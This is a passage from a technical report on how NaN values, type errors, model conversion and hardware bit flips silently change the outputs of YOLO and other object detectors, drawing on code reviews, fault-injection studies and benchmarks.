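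The later Darknet copy at DragonFly BSD makes the same comparison in plain C, but for detection it usually runs separate code that uses the processor's vector instructions. On Intel processors, the vector instruction for finding a maximum returns its second input if either input is NaN, so the result depends on their order. PyTorch's max pooling checks for NaN and passes it on. The same network and picture can therefore produce different results in Darknet and PyTorch once a NaN appears.

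### The confidence threshold

Two ways of applying the confidence threshold give the same result for every ordinary score:

- keep the box if its score is above the threshold
- skip the box if its score is at or below the threshold

Both tests are false for NaN. The first therefore drops the box, and the second keeps it.

The Darknet/YOLO 5.0 documentation describes the first form, in which the program selects detections with a score above the threshold. The YOLO layer in OpenCV 4.5.5 uses the same test and sets a score to zero unless it is above the threshold, according to code that a forum user quotes in *Yolo objectness parameter (called p0) vs probability parameters*. Aptitude Toolbox, a Python package that runs YOLOv4 through OpenCV, also selects only scores above the threshold. If a NaN spreads to the network's whole output in any of these programs, the user sees no boxes, just as with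 an empty scene.

A Paperspace tutorial that builds YOLOv3 in PyTorch first sets the rows of low-scoring boxes to zero, then keeps every row whose object score isn't zero. A row with a NaN score gets through the first step whether the program multiplies low-scoring rows by zero, which leaves NaN unchanged, or overwrites rows with scores below the threshold, since NaN doesn't count as below any number. The second step then keeps the row because NaN is not equal to zero. The user could get thousands of meaningless boxes, but at least the failure would be obvious.

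Mixing the two forms in one program can cause a memory error. In the code that Yuens annotates, one function receives the threshold and creates the list of boxes, and a second receives it again and fills the list. Redmon's YOLOv3 code counted the boxes with object scores above the threshold to decide how much memory to reserve. When filling the list, it skipped boxes with scores at or below the threshold. If all 10,647 scores were NaN, the program would reserve no space for boxes, then try to store all of them and most likely crash. Bochkovskiy's continuation replaced the second test with the first form, and a comment in the code says the old test handled NaN incorrectly.

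### Duplicate removal

Boxes can have ordinary scores but invalid coordinates. For example, the last layer of YOLOv2-tiny has 425 biases, one for each number it outputs per grid cell. If the bias for one anchor's width were NaN, all 169 boxes from that anchor would have NaN widths. Their scores would be unaffected, so those scoring above the threshold would still be kept, and any overlap calculated from them would be NaN.

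A copy of Darknet's code on Hugging Face removes the lower-scoring of two boxes if their overlap is above the limit. A Python function in ROS (2019) keeps that box if the overlap is at or below the limit, which gives the same result for ordinary boxes.

| Case | Darknet | Python function |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring box has a NaN coordinate | It removes no other box | It removes every other box |
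| A lower-scoring box has a NaN coordinate | It stays | The function removes it |
| Two boxes are infinitely wide | Both stay | The lower-scoring one goes |

The first case is the most serious. The Python function starts by comparing the highest-scoring box with all the others. If that box has a NaN coordinate, every overlap is NaN and no other box meets the condition for being kept. The function then returns only the invalid box, so it could discard every correct detection it received.

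NaN scores also disturb the sorting. NumPy places NaN after all ordinary numbers, and the Python function reverses that order to put the best box first, so a box with a NaN score would rank first. Darknet's sorting code, as ROS reproduces it, treats two scores as equal if neither is higher, so NaN would count as equal to both 0.6 and 0.9. If the scores started in the order 0.6, NaN, 0.9, a sort that compared only neighbours would leave that order unchanged. The 0.6 box could then remove the better 0.9 box as its duplicate. Darknet's threshold normally turns NaN scores into zero before sorting, so the problem would arise mainly in programs that reuse the sorting code without that step.

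### Tests of robots with abnormal values

Nobody appears to have measured how often these comparisons go wrong in detectors, but there is evidence from robots. Hutchison and colleagues used ASTAA, a tool that intercepts messages between the parts of a running robot system. It replaces selected values, such as a speed, with values from a list known to cause problems, including NaN and the largest possible integer. It leaves the other messages unchanged so the system can reach its normal working state. This mattered because 74 of the 133 bugs the researchers could classify appeared only after certain start-up messages or when more messages followed the bad value.

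The robot sped up indefinitely because its check for exceeding the speed limit was false for NaN. A threshold test that lets a NaN score through has the same kind of fault.

The researchers analysed more than 150 of the bugs they found in the 17 systems, covering 11 projects. They judged that checks on individual values, such as rejecting NaN or numbers outside a range, would have prevented 58 bugs. Consistency checks would have prevented another 40 by comparing values that should agree, such as an array's size and the product of its width and height. Darknet lacks such a check for its two anchor settings. Only 14 bugs would have escaped both kinds of check. A single wrong value in one field could trigger about 42% of the bugs, so an ordinary sensor glitch might be enough.

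*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) examines bugs that do not crash the program. The team checked safety invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit. In a self-driving ground vehicle, 22 of 27 bugs were found only through these checks. The paper's table gives 38 of 75 across nine systems, but its text gives different numbers for two of the smaller systems. A test that checks only for crashes would miss these bugs, just as it would miss a detector that silently returns no boxes.

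Negative and NaN speeds broke the speed limit in several systems. Zizyte and colleagues suspect that the programmers had checked whether the speed was "not below the limit". That explains the negative speeds, since −10 is below a limit of 5 even if the robot is reversing too fast. It doesn't explain NaN, because "NaN is below the limit" is false, so a "not below" check would raise the alarm. A test for "above the limit" would miss NaN, as it did in the 2018 robot.

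Both studies tested robot software, and neither fed NaN to a neural network. They show that experienced teams make this mistake in ordinary code, but their counts cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs in detectors.

### NaN during training

During training, a single NaN can ruin the whole network. Each step changes a weight according to

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

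where the gradient measures how the cost changes with that weight. If the cost of one picture is NaN, the gradients of nearly all the weights usually are too, and one step replaces them all. Later steps cannot repair the damage, because NaN minus any number is still NaN.

Some programs skip a training step if they find a NaN gradient, but this does not protect the running averages for batch normalization, which the program updates before it calculates gradients. In the Hugging Face copy of YOLOv7, each new average is 97% of the old one plus 3% of the current value, so one NaN makes every later average NaN. Training could continue normally because it uses the current values, but the finished detector would use the damaged average and fail.

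NaN is common enough in Darknet training that Bochkovskiy's version has a standard GitHub label for reports of no detections, a NaN average loss or low accuracy. Reports with this label date from as late as April 2024, but the label does not show how many of them involved NaN. Darknet prints the average loss during training, so a user who watches the screen can notice the problem. Someone who receives only the weights file does not see that output, and the file has the right length and loads without an error.

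In Darknet's plain C code, a NaN during training can also damage memory. Max pooling records the position of the largest value in each window so that training can send the gradient back to it. If the whole window is NaN, the recorded position is −1. The ROS and DragonFly BSD copies of Darknet both use −1 as an array index without checking, and add the gradient to whatever is stored just before the array. On Linux, glibc often keeps the size of the array's memory block there, so the program might crash later when it resizes or frees the block. Most people train on graphics cards, where Darknet runs different code.

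### Tools that look for numerical defects

Some tools search a network's design for operations that could produce NaN or infinity. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RANUM, which builds on two earlier tools. DEBAR finds possible defects, and GRIST tries to trigger them.

RANUM first calculates the range of values that can reach each operation. One of its test programs multiplies two inputs by weights, adds a bias and applies softmax. If the inputs, weights and biases all lie between −10 and 10, the product lies between −200 and 200, and adding the bias widens this to between −210 and 210. Softmax turns the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. The program then calculates a cost from

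y log(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is the correct label. The range for p includes 0 and 1, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so RANUM flags both logarithms. The failure can happen even when the network is right. If y and p are both 1, the second part is zero times minus infinity, which is NaN. Darknet avoids this fault in its YOLOv3 training code, which uses the difference y − p directly and takes no logarithm.

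The tool then tries to confirm each defect by finding weights and an input that trigger it, and a training example that would produce such weights in one step. Finally, it suggests a fix, usually limiting a value to a safe range. The same method can protect a running detector.

The researchers tested RANUM on 63 programs with 79 known defects. It found all 79, whereas DEBAR found 48, mainly because DEBAR cannot analyse the networks that PyTorch builds while a program runs. RANUM triggered every defect with chosen weights. When a training example was also needed, it succeeded in 733 of 790 runs, or 92.78%. Random search succeeded in 82%, which means many of the defects were easy to trigger.

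A successful run proves that a failure is possible but not that it is likely, since real training takes many steps on real pictures. The researchers compared RANUM's fixes with those of the original programmers in 53 cases. They judged that 13 needed no fix, in some cases because the failure would hardly ever occur in practice. They rated RANUM's fix as equal or better in 37 of the other 40, but those 37 include cases where the programmers had not proposed a fix.

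Limiting the input alone removed every defect in 37 of the 79 cases, limiting the weights alone did so in 72, and limiting both did so in all 79. People who publish a network can therefore prevent more of these failures than users who can only check their input images.

RANUM would miss some of the faults described in this section. Its user has to specify which weight values are valid, and would naturally require variances to be zero or above. RANUM would then classify the square root as safe, even though a misaligned weights file could still supply a negative variance. It also analyses only the network's own operations, so it would not check a threshold test or duplicate removal that runs afterwards in ordinary C or Python. Li and colleagues report that RANUM failed to confirm two defects that occur only when a divisor is very close to zero. Dividing by the combined area of two boxes carries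 the same risk.

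## Faults in Python detectors and in converted models

Most of the code faults described so far are in C, but many people now run detectors from Python. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Python itself prevents overflow and underflow errors. This is true of Python's integers, but a detector does most of its arithmetic on other kinds of number.

### What Python does and does not prevent

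Python's whole numbers have no fixed size limit, so Python would calculate the correct total of 4,294,967,296 outputs for the layer in the CVE entry, where Darknet's calculation wraps to zero. Python also stops with an error if a program tries to read item 81 of an 80-item list.

Python's floating-point numbers do have limits, and multiplying 10²⁰⁰ by itself gives infinity without an error. Detectors also keep pixels, weights and boxes in NumPy or PyTorch arrays, where whole numbers have a fixed size. Multiplying the same layer settings as 32-bit array elements gives zero again, with no message. Pixels usually have only eight bits, enough for values from 0 to 255. If a program brightens a picture by adding 60 to every element of a NumPy array, a pixel of 220 becomes 24, because 280 wraps around at 256. The brightest parts of the picture turn nearly black. OpenCV's addition function stops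 at 255 instead.

Python also accepts some negative array positions, counting them back from the end. Position −1 means the last item, so a program that uses −1 for "no class" could label a box with the last name in its list. Crops can fail for the same reason. If a box extends five pixels past the left edge of a picture 640 pixels wide and the program crops columns −5 to 100 in NumPy, the crop would start at column 635 and end at column 100, so it would be empty.

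Memory errors also remain possible in the compiled code beneath Python, where GPU-Fuzz found its 13 bugs.

### Faults that dynamic typing adds

A C programmer declares the type of each variable, and the compiler checks how the program uses it. In Python, the same name can refer to a whole number and later to an array. Programmers can add type hints, but Python does not enforce them. The resulting type faults can affect a learned algorithm in several ways through array libraries, although Bloomfield and colleagues thought it unclear how they could do so.

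One fault is implicit conversion, in which the library changes a number's type without an explicit instruction in the code. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a security review, lists several places where the code calls PyTorch's older function `torch.Tensor` instead of `torch.tensor`. The older function converts whole numbers to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every whole number above 16,777,216. Also, `torch.Tensor(80)` creates an array of 80 elements containing whatever was in memory, while `torch.tensor(80)` creates an array containing the number 80.

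When a program writes fractions into a NumPy array of whole numbers, NumPy drops everything after the decimal point, so a box centre of 0.74, measured as a fraction of the picture's width, becomes 0.

Another way is broadcasting, in which the library repeats a smaller array until it fits a larger one. Suppose a program has one box from each of four pictures and needs to multiply each box by its own picture's scale factor:

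```python
import numpy as np

boxes = np.array([[10, 10, 50, 50],    # left, top, right, bottom
                  [20, 20, 60, 60],
                  [30, 30, 70, 70],
                  [40, 40, 80, 80]])
scale = np.array([1, 2, 3, 4])         # one factor per box

print(boxes * scale)
```

The second box should become (40, 40, 120, 120), but the program prints (20, 40, 180, 240) because NumPy has applied the four factors to the four coordinates of every box instead of applying one factor to each box. This silent failure appears only when there are exactly four boxes. With three or five, the sizes don't match and NumPy stops with an error. With one box, the answer is correct, so a programmer who tested the code on one picture would see nothing wrong. Writing `scale[:, None]` in the last line fixes the fault.

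Broadcasting can also damage training. If a program subtracts a row of 16 labels from a column of 16 predictions, the library subtracts every label from every prediction and returns 256 differences. The mean of their squares looks like an ordinary loss, but minimising it pushes every prediction towards the average label.

### The review of YOLOv7

YOLOv7 is a Python and PyTorch detector from Academia Sinica, a research institute in Taiwan. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed one version of its code in 2023. The team included Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on the 2020 case study of YOLO's C code. Two consultants spent two engineer-weeks on possible threats, and two others spent two engineer-weeks on the code. They read the most exposed parts by hand and ran the static analysis tools Semgrep and CodeQL. They did not have time to check in detail whether the network's layers matched the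 published designs.

Crighton and colleagues reported 12 findings:

| Severity | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | Shell commands (two findings), pickle files, configuration files, pretrained models |
| Medium | 2 | Unchecked images, model tracing |
| Low | 4 | Unencrypted downloads, a weak check on video addresses, unpacking of unverified files, wrong image size for a traced model |
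| Informational | 1 | No tests |

All five high-severity findings could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. The attacker could use a pickle file, a shell command built from unchecked text, or Python's eval function, which YOLOv7 uses to run text from configuration files and pretrained models as code. The reviewers rated all five as difficult to exploit.

The finding on unchecked images concerns the code that prepares pictures for Triton, a server program for running neural networks. The code divides by the picture's width and height, and dividing an ordinary Python number by zero raises an error, so a malformed image with a width of zero would stop the program. If the width were in a NumPy array, the result would be infinity or NaN with at most a warning, and the program would continue. A valid picture 2,000 pixels wide and one pixel high would also stop the code, because its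 height would shrink to zero, which OpenCV rejects.

The code printed in the review also contains a less obvious fault that is not among the 12 findings. When it converts boxes back to the original picture's coordinates, it divides horizontal positions by the height of the network's input and vertical positions by the width. The error has no effect when the input is square, as it usually is. The centre of a 1,280 by 720 photograph is at (640, 360), but with an input 640 wide and 384 high, the code would put it at about (1,066, 206).

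The project had no tests of individual functions. Its developers tested the whole model on labelled pictures, which measures accuracy but is unlikely to cover a zero-width image or an unusual input shape. Crighton and colleagues concluded that proper tests would have prevented several of the faults they found. They also rated the code's arithmetic as weak, because it is poorly documented and mixes whole numbers, floating-point numbers and arrays.

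### What a trace leaves out

Tracing is a way to prepare a PyTorch model for use outside Python. PyTorch runs the model once on an example input and records the operations it performs. It does not record the choices that led to them. Suppose a model contains a rule like the one Ultralytics uses to scale pixels:

if the largest pixel value is above 1, divide every value by 255

If the example contains values between 0 and 1, the model doesn't divide them, so the trace leaves the division out. The traced model then passes values up to 255, which the original model can handle, to the first layer unchanged and without any message. If the example contains values up to 255, the traced model divides every picture, including those already between 0 and 1.

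Crighton and colleagues found choices of this kind in YOLOv7's code, including in the file that defines the network. PyTorch can warn about them during tracing, but YOLOv7 loses some of those warnings because of how it saves and reloads the model first. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* reports that the company generated an input for which the traced and original models gave different outputs, but it does not say how far any box moved or how many ordinary photographs would be affected. The company was mainly concerned that an attacker could publish a model that misbehaves only after tracing, when the user has already tested the original.

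The reviewers recommend combining tracing with scripting, which translates the code itself and so keeps both branches of a conditional. PyTorch also has a checker that compares the trace with the original on further inputs, but it can find a difference only if one of those inputs makes the code take a different branch.

A separate fault can occur when YOLOv7 corrects the requested image size. The width and height must be multiples of a fixed number, usually 32, so a request for 600 pixels becomes 608, but the detection script still passes 600 to the tracing code. Halving 600 three times gives 75, an odd number, so layers that should produce grids of the same size no longer match and the program stops. The default size of 640 avoids the problem. This was the only finding the reviewers rated as easy to exploit.

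### The verdict and later versions

Crighton and colleagues judged YOLOv7 unsuitable for uses that are security-critical or need high availability, such as autonomous vehicles. Trail of Bits was concerned that companies had put an academic prototype into products, and said the review was not a criticism of its developers. Trail of Bits contacted the maintainers four times between May and July 2023 and received no reply. The faults were still there when it published its findings in November 2023.

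These findings may not apply to newer YOLO versions, many of which come from Ultralytics and use separate code. As described earlier, Ultralytics' current software rejects arrays with a height or width of zero and can load weights without running code stored in the weights file.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a network with two output branches. The default branch aims to give one box per object, so it needs no separate step to remove duplicates. The other branch gives several boxes per object and needs that step. According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), the simpler design leaves fewer unusual operations to convert. But some target programs cannot run the default branch, so the export automatically switches to the other one. Someone could therefore test the default branch in PyTorch and deploy the other. If the receiving program does not remove duplicates, it will report several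 boxes for one object.

### Faults introduced by conversion

Converting a model can make it much faster. YOLO26 can be exported to 19 formats besides PyTorch's own, including ONNX, Nvidia's TensorRT and Google's LiteRT for phones. The converter has to replace each operation with an equivalent one in the new format, but two libraries may define the same operation slightly differently.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 reported problems with the ONNX converters for PyTorch and TensorFlow. About three quarters of the defects were in the step that translates individual operations. In a third of the failures, the converter produced a model that computed something different from the original. These proportions cover only reported problems, so they do not show how often conversions fail, and silent failures are probably under-reported.

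Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, deliberately introduced faults like these into four vision models, including the detector Faster R-CNN. One fault puts the axes of the weights in the wrong order. If a layer has 256 input and 256 output channels, swapping those two axes leaves the array's shape unchanged, so a shape check doesn't catch the error. Another fault flips each small grid of weights, which can happen because some libraries define convolution with a mirrored grid. A third changes the order of box coordinates from (x, y, width, height) to (y, x, height, width). If this order were used for finished boxes, a tall, narrow box around a pedestrian would become a short, wide box somewhere else in the picture.

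The researchers then asked an AI agent to find and repair the faults without telling it what they were. Across all their tests, it repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound models unchanged. But on the detector it repaired only two kinds of fault, both in how other software reads the model's outputs. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the lack of a reliable record of the detector's expected activations. They do not recommend the agent as a substitute for comparing a converted model with the original when the original is available.

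### Measured changes in detectors

Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, made that comparison for a small YOLO26 model on an Nvidia Jetson, a computer for robots and other devices. They trained it separately on four kinds of fruit, then ran the same weights in PyTorch and TensorRT. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how well the detector's boxes match the labelled ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points each TensorRT version gained or lost:

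| Fruit | PyTorch, 32-bit | TensorRT, 32-bit | TensorRT, 16-bit | TensorRT, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangoes | 72.28 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −2.13 |
| Blueberries | 67.30 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −3.66 |
| Strawberries | 86.43 | −0.52 | −0.54 | −3.93 |
| Apples | 49.54 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −2.38 |

The 16-bit version lost only slightly more than the 32-bit one, so most of its small loss came with the move to TensorRT rather than from the use of 16-bit numbers. The comparison does not separate the possible causes, such as rounding and differences in how the PyTorch and TensorRT versions prepare images. The 16-bit version processed about 67 to 75 images a second, compared with 26 or 27 in PyTorch.

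The 8-bit version was no faster than the 16-bit one, but it used 12% to 14% less energy. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels. The converter runs the model on sample pictures to find the range of each set of activations, then spreads the levels across that range. If the range is −4 to 4, neighbouring levels are about 0.03 apart, and any value outside it becomes −4 or 4, whichever is closer.

Software that only tidies up a converted model can also change its boxes. The ONNX Optimizer merges or removes operations to make a model faster, and its changes should not affect the results. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, compared 130 models before and after optimisation. The outputs changed in 5 of the 30 detection and segmentation models:

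| Model | Detections that matched (F1 score) | Average overlap with the original boxes |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 99.99% | 100% |
| YOLOv2 | 99.95% | 88.49% |
| Tiny YOLOv3 | 99.18% | 89.35% |
| YOLOv3 (two versions) | 99.45% | 84.81% |

The models still detected nearly every object, with the same top label, but the overlap figures suggest that some YOLO boxes had moved. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the F1 score. The researchers counted matches at overlap limits of 50%, 75% and 90%. If the F1 score is an average over all three, at least 98% of YOLOv3's boxes must have overlapped by 90% or more, which would put the average overlap above 88%. The overlap calculation may have paired boxes by their place in the output list, so that a change in order looked like movement. The result is good evidence that the optimiser changed the output, but weaker evidence of how far the boxes moved.

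Louloudakis and Rajan traced differences in other models to two causes. The optimiser upgraded some files to a newer version of the format without warning, and it sometimes failed to merge batch normalization into the weights correctly. For 12 of the 130 models, it either crashed or produced a file that would not run.

### Decisions that change while accuracy does not

An average such as mAP can hide changes that cancel out. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) compared classifiers' answers on each of 7,854 images. One 8-bit version of the ResNet-50 network corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones. Its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but 4.07% of its answers changed, including some that went from one wrong label to another.

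When accuracy stayed about the same after conversion, the labels that changed were mostly for pictures where the original network's top two labels had nearly equal scores. Rane therefore chose the 200 pictures with the closest scores from a separate set before converting anything. Checking only these 200 flagged all 40 converted versions that had changed at least 0.5% of their labels on the full set. A similar test for a detector could use pictures with boxes that score just above and below the confidence threshold, but Rane did not test detectors.

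None of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed any answers. This seems to conflict with *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025), which reports that moving ResNet classifiers from PyTorch to LiteRT lowered accuracy by between 0.83% and 1.77% before any reduction in precision. That paper attributes the loss to differences between the two frameworks. Rane also tested LiteRT but prepared each image once and gave every program the same numbers. Differences in image preparation may therefore explain part of the loss in the Android tests.

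### Different decoders and different resizing

Two correct programs can read different pixels from the same JPEG file. *SysNoise* (2023) explains that some libraries use a faster, less exact calculation to turn compressed data back into pixels. OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg can produce slightly different colours, and accuracy drops if a network trained with one decoder runs with another. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) shows that OpenCV's pixels differ from those of PIL, Pillow's predecessor, along the edges of objects, which a detector relies on to place its boxes.

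Resizing adds another difference, because libraries use different methods to estimate colours at positions between the original pixels. The effect is usually small. In tests of detectors, *ML-EXray* (2021) found that a different resizing function changed mAP by 0.1%. Putting the colour channels in the wrong order or scaling the pixel values incorrectly lowered mAP by up to 4%.

Changing a picture's proportions matters much more than the method of estimating colours. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports tests of networks that measure a baby's head in ultrasound pictures. With the same pictures and weights, the average error was 16.59 millimetres when the program padded each picture to fit and 49.45 millimetres when it stretched each picture. Stretching made every head measurement too small. These networks measure one object rather than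 detecting many, but a detector's boxes depend on proportions in the same way.

The error from stretching also varied much more between the five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 12.03 millimetres compared with 0.57 for padding. Switching from stretching to padding removed most of this variation without changing any weights, but an engineer who saw such uneven results could easily blame the training.

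## How much a corrupted value changes the detections

One wrong number among millions can leave every box unchanged or fill the picture with false boxes, depending mostly on which of the number's 32 bits has changed.

### One weight and its bits

The weight 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so Darknet stores it with an exponent field of 122, or 01111010 in binary. Changing the first of those eight digits to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Other flips do far less:

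| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.05 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.8 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.034 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.049999997, a change of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Only one of the 32 possible bit flips in a weight produces a huge number. Several others shrink the weight almost to zero, which removes one small term from a sum that may have thousands.

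The effect of a bit flip also depends on the starting value. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 1.5 into NaN but turns 3 into almost zero, because numbers from 2 upwards already have a 1 in that position. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier, with 65,536 single-bit flips for each of two exponent bits. The same flip hardly changed accuracy for some ranges of activations but lowered it sharply for others.

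### From a huge weight to a false box

A convolutional layer uses each weight at every position in the picture. If a weight of 0.05 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁷ and the program multiplies it by an activation of 0.5, the product is 8.5 × 10³⁶, which still fits in a 32-bit number. Batch normalization does not reduce it to a normal size, because a trained detector uses a variance fixed during training. One whole channel then contains enormous numbers, and the next layer spreads them to nearly all its activations, as both positive and negative values.

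If no earlier calculation overflows, the last layer's raw outputs are so far from zero that the logistic function gives 0 or 1. YOLOv3 applies this function to the object score and to each class score separately, so the detector can report an object with a confidence of 1.00 where there is none. Elsewhere in the same picture, a real object's score can drop to zero. The exponential in the width formula gives a width of zero or infinity.

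A corrupted activation starts at one position and affects one picture. A corrupted weight affects a whole channel in every later picture.

### Random flips in three detectors

In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) tested YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with 32-bit numbers. They took 1,000 pictures each from COCO, which shows everyday scenes, and from KITTI and Lyft, which come from cameras on cars. They ran YOLOv3 on all three collections, Faster R-CNN on COCO and KITTI, and RetinaNet on COCO.

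Each time a network processed a picture, the researchers flipped one random bit in a convolutional layer and restored it afterwards. They made 50,000 flips, testing weights and activations separately. They compared the boxes with those from an undisturbed run.

Their measure, IVMOD (Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection), counts affected pictures instead of affected boxes. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object by at least 50%. An algorithm pairs boxes with objects to get the best overall match, ignoring confidence scores. Any box left over is an invented object, and any labelled object left over is a missed one. IVMOD has two parts:

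silent corruption = runs in which the number of missed or invented objects changed, without NaN or infinity / all runs

detectable error = runs that produced NaN or infinity / all runs

Weight flips silently corrupted between 1.5% and 4.2% of pictures, depending on the network and collection, and activation flips corrupted between 0.4% and 1.8%. The figures for weights are close to 1 in 32, or 3.1%, the rate expected if just one of the 32 bits caused nearly all the corruption. When the researchers analyzed the flips by bit position, they found that almost all the harmful weight flips were in the highest exponent bit.

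IVMOD counts a picture with one extra box the same as a picture with 300, so it needs a separate measure of severity. It also counts a picture as corrupted if the fault corrects a mistake, but it misses a picture in which one false box replaces another, because the totals stay the same.

### Why average precision can mislead

In the same experiments, flipping one weight bit per picture lowered YOLOv3's average precision on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4% (AP-50, which requires an overlap of 50%). The researchers chose a new bit for every picture, so the drop did not come from a single wrong weight affecting the whole test. Detections changed in only 3.2% of the 1,000 pictures.

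To calculate average precision, a program lists all the boxes of one class from all the pictures, most confident first. As it works down the list, it plots precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). Average precision is the area under that curve, averaged over the classes.

Suppose 1,000 pictures contain 100 cars, and a detector finds 90 of them with no false boxes. Its average precision for cars is 90%. A fault in one picture then adds 300 false car boxes with a confidence of 1.00. These go to the top of the list, which is sorted by confidence, so even after the program has counted all 90 correct boxes, only 90 of the 390 boxes counted are right. Average precision falls to about 21%, although 999 pictures are unaffected. If the false boxes had very low confidence scores, they would go to the bottom of the list and average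 precision would stay at 90%.

Average precision can also barely change when a fault causes serious errors in a few pictures. When Qutub and colleagues flipped activation bits in Faster R-CNN on KITTI, average precision changed by less than 0.1%. But in 0.7% of the pictures, the network lost objects, on average a third of those it had correctly detected. That is about two objects in 1,000 across the whole collection, too few to noticeably change average precision. A car whose detector failed this way could still miss a pedestrian.

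### Missed and invented objects

The table gives averages for the pictures that a flip silently corrupted:

| Network and pictures | Invented objects, activation flip | Invented objects, weight flip | Correct detections lost, activation flip | Correct detections lost, weight flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 | 198 | 42.2% | 23.3% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 | 59 | 41.3% | 21.7% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 145 | 46.6% | 21.3% |
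| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 | 7 | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 | 0 | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 29.6% |

In YOLOv3, false objects greatly outnumber missed ones. At the average rates for KITTI, a bit flip in a weight would remove about two of the ten objects detected in a street scene and add 59 false ones. In Faster R-CNN, faults cause missed objects but almost no false ones.

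The false boxes in YOLOv3 fit the arithmetic above. They raised the average confidence in corrupted pictures from between 0.51 and 0.65 to at least 0.99. Some had no width or height, and others filled the whole picture. After weight flips on KITTI, false boxes covered 81% of the picture on average. Only 2.5% of the area that the detector had originally marked as occupied became empty, because false boxes covered most of the places where it no longer detected real objects. A car that relies on this output would be more likely to brake unnecessarily than to drive into an occupied space that the detector had marked as empty.

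These figures leave out runs with NaN or infinite values, which Qutub and colleagues treat as less dangerous because a program can detect them. These values occurred in about 0.9% of activation flips in YOLOv3 and were negligible in the other tests. If a program doesn't check for them and returns no boxes, these runs would add to the missed objects.

The researchers also held individual bits at 1 while YOLOv3 processed a 126-frame Lyft video, which is closer to a software fault that leaves a wrong weight in memory. They tried 1,000 random faults in weights and 1,000 in activations, and looked for false objects that stayed in roughly the same place for at least 10 of 15 frames (about half a second of video). When the highest exponent bit of a weight was held at 1, such objects appeared 96% of the time and covered more than 81% of the picture on average. Over all 32 bits, the rate was 3% for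 weights and 1.8% for activations. The detector persistently missed real objects much less often.

Extra boxes also slow detection, because duplicate removal compares them with one another. *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (Sistla et al., 2025) reports that 31 deliberately chosen bit flips made detection up to 20.4 times slower.

### Stuck bits in Darknet

In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe experiments on Darknet that were first published in 2019. They fixed single bits at 0 or 1 in the weights of YOLOv3-tiny, testing about 112,000 faults across twelve layers on seven pictures each. They called a result unsafe if the number of detected objects or their labels changed, or if the location of the top-ranked object shifted by more than 5%.

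Every unsafe result came from a fault in an exponent bit. Faults in the sign or fraction bits had little or no effect. *Weight bit sensitivity analysis and FPRH based hardening strategy* also identifies flips in the high exponent bits as the main cause of lost mean average precision.

The results also depended on the picture. One crowded photograph of horses produced more unsafe results than the other six pictures, especially with faults in the first layer, and in one case the network detected a single sheep. Seven pictures are too few to show which kinds of scene are most at risk. The study's failure rates also cannot be compared directly with those for bit flips, because fixing a bit at the value it already has changes nothing.

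*Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) uses "fault injection" in a different sense. It tested newer YOLO versions on pictures altered to imitate problems such as fog, blur and camera failures, and did not corrupt the networks' weights or activations.

### Neutron beams and blocks of wrong values

In neutron-beam experiments, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested YOLOv1 and YOLOv3 in Darknet, and Faster R-CNN in the Caffe framework. They classed an error as critical if it changed the detections, and tolerable if it changed only the numbers in the network's output. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every configuration.

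| Network | Critical share of silent errors, ECC off | Critical share of silent errors, ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit | Not tested | 27% |

The paper says critical errors make up a larger share with ECC on because ECC removes mostly harmless errors. This cannot fully explain YOLOv1's 61% share, because ECC reduced its silent errors by only 21%. If there were 100 silent errors without ECC, 8 of them critical, 79 would remain with ECC on. Even if all 8 critical errors were among those, their share would be only about 10%. The 61% figure therefore needs caution, and YOLOv3's results are a better guide to a typical detector.

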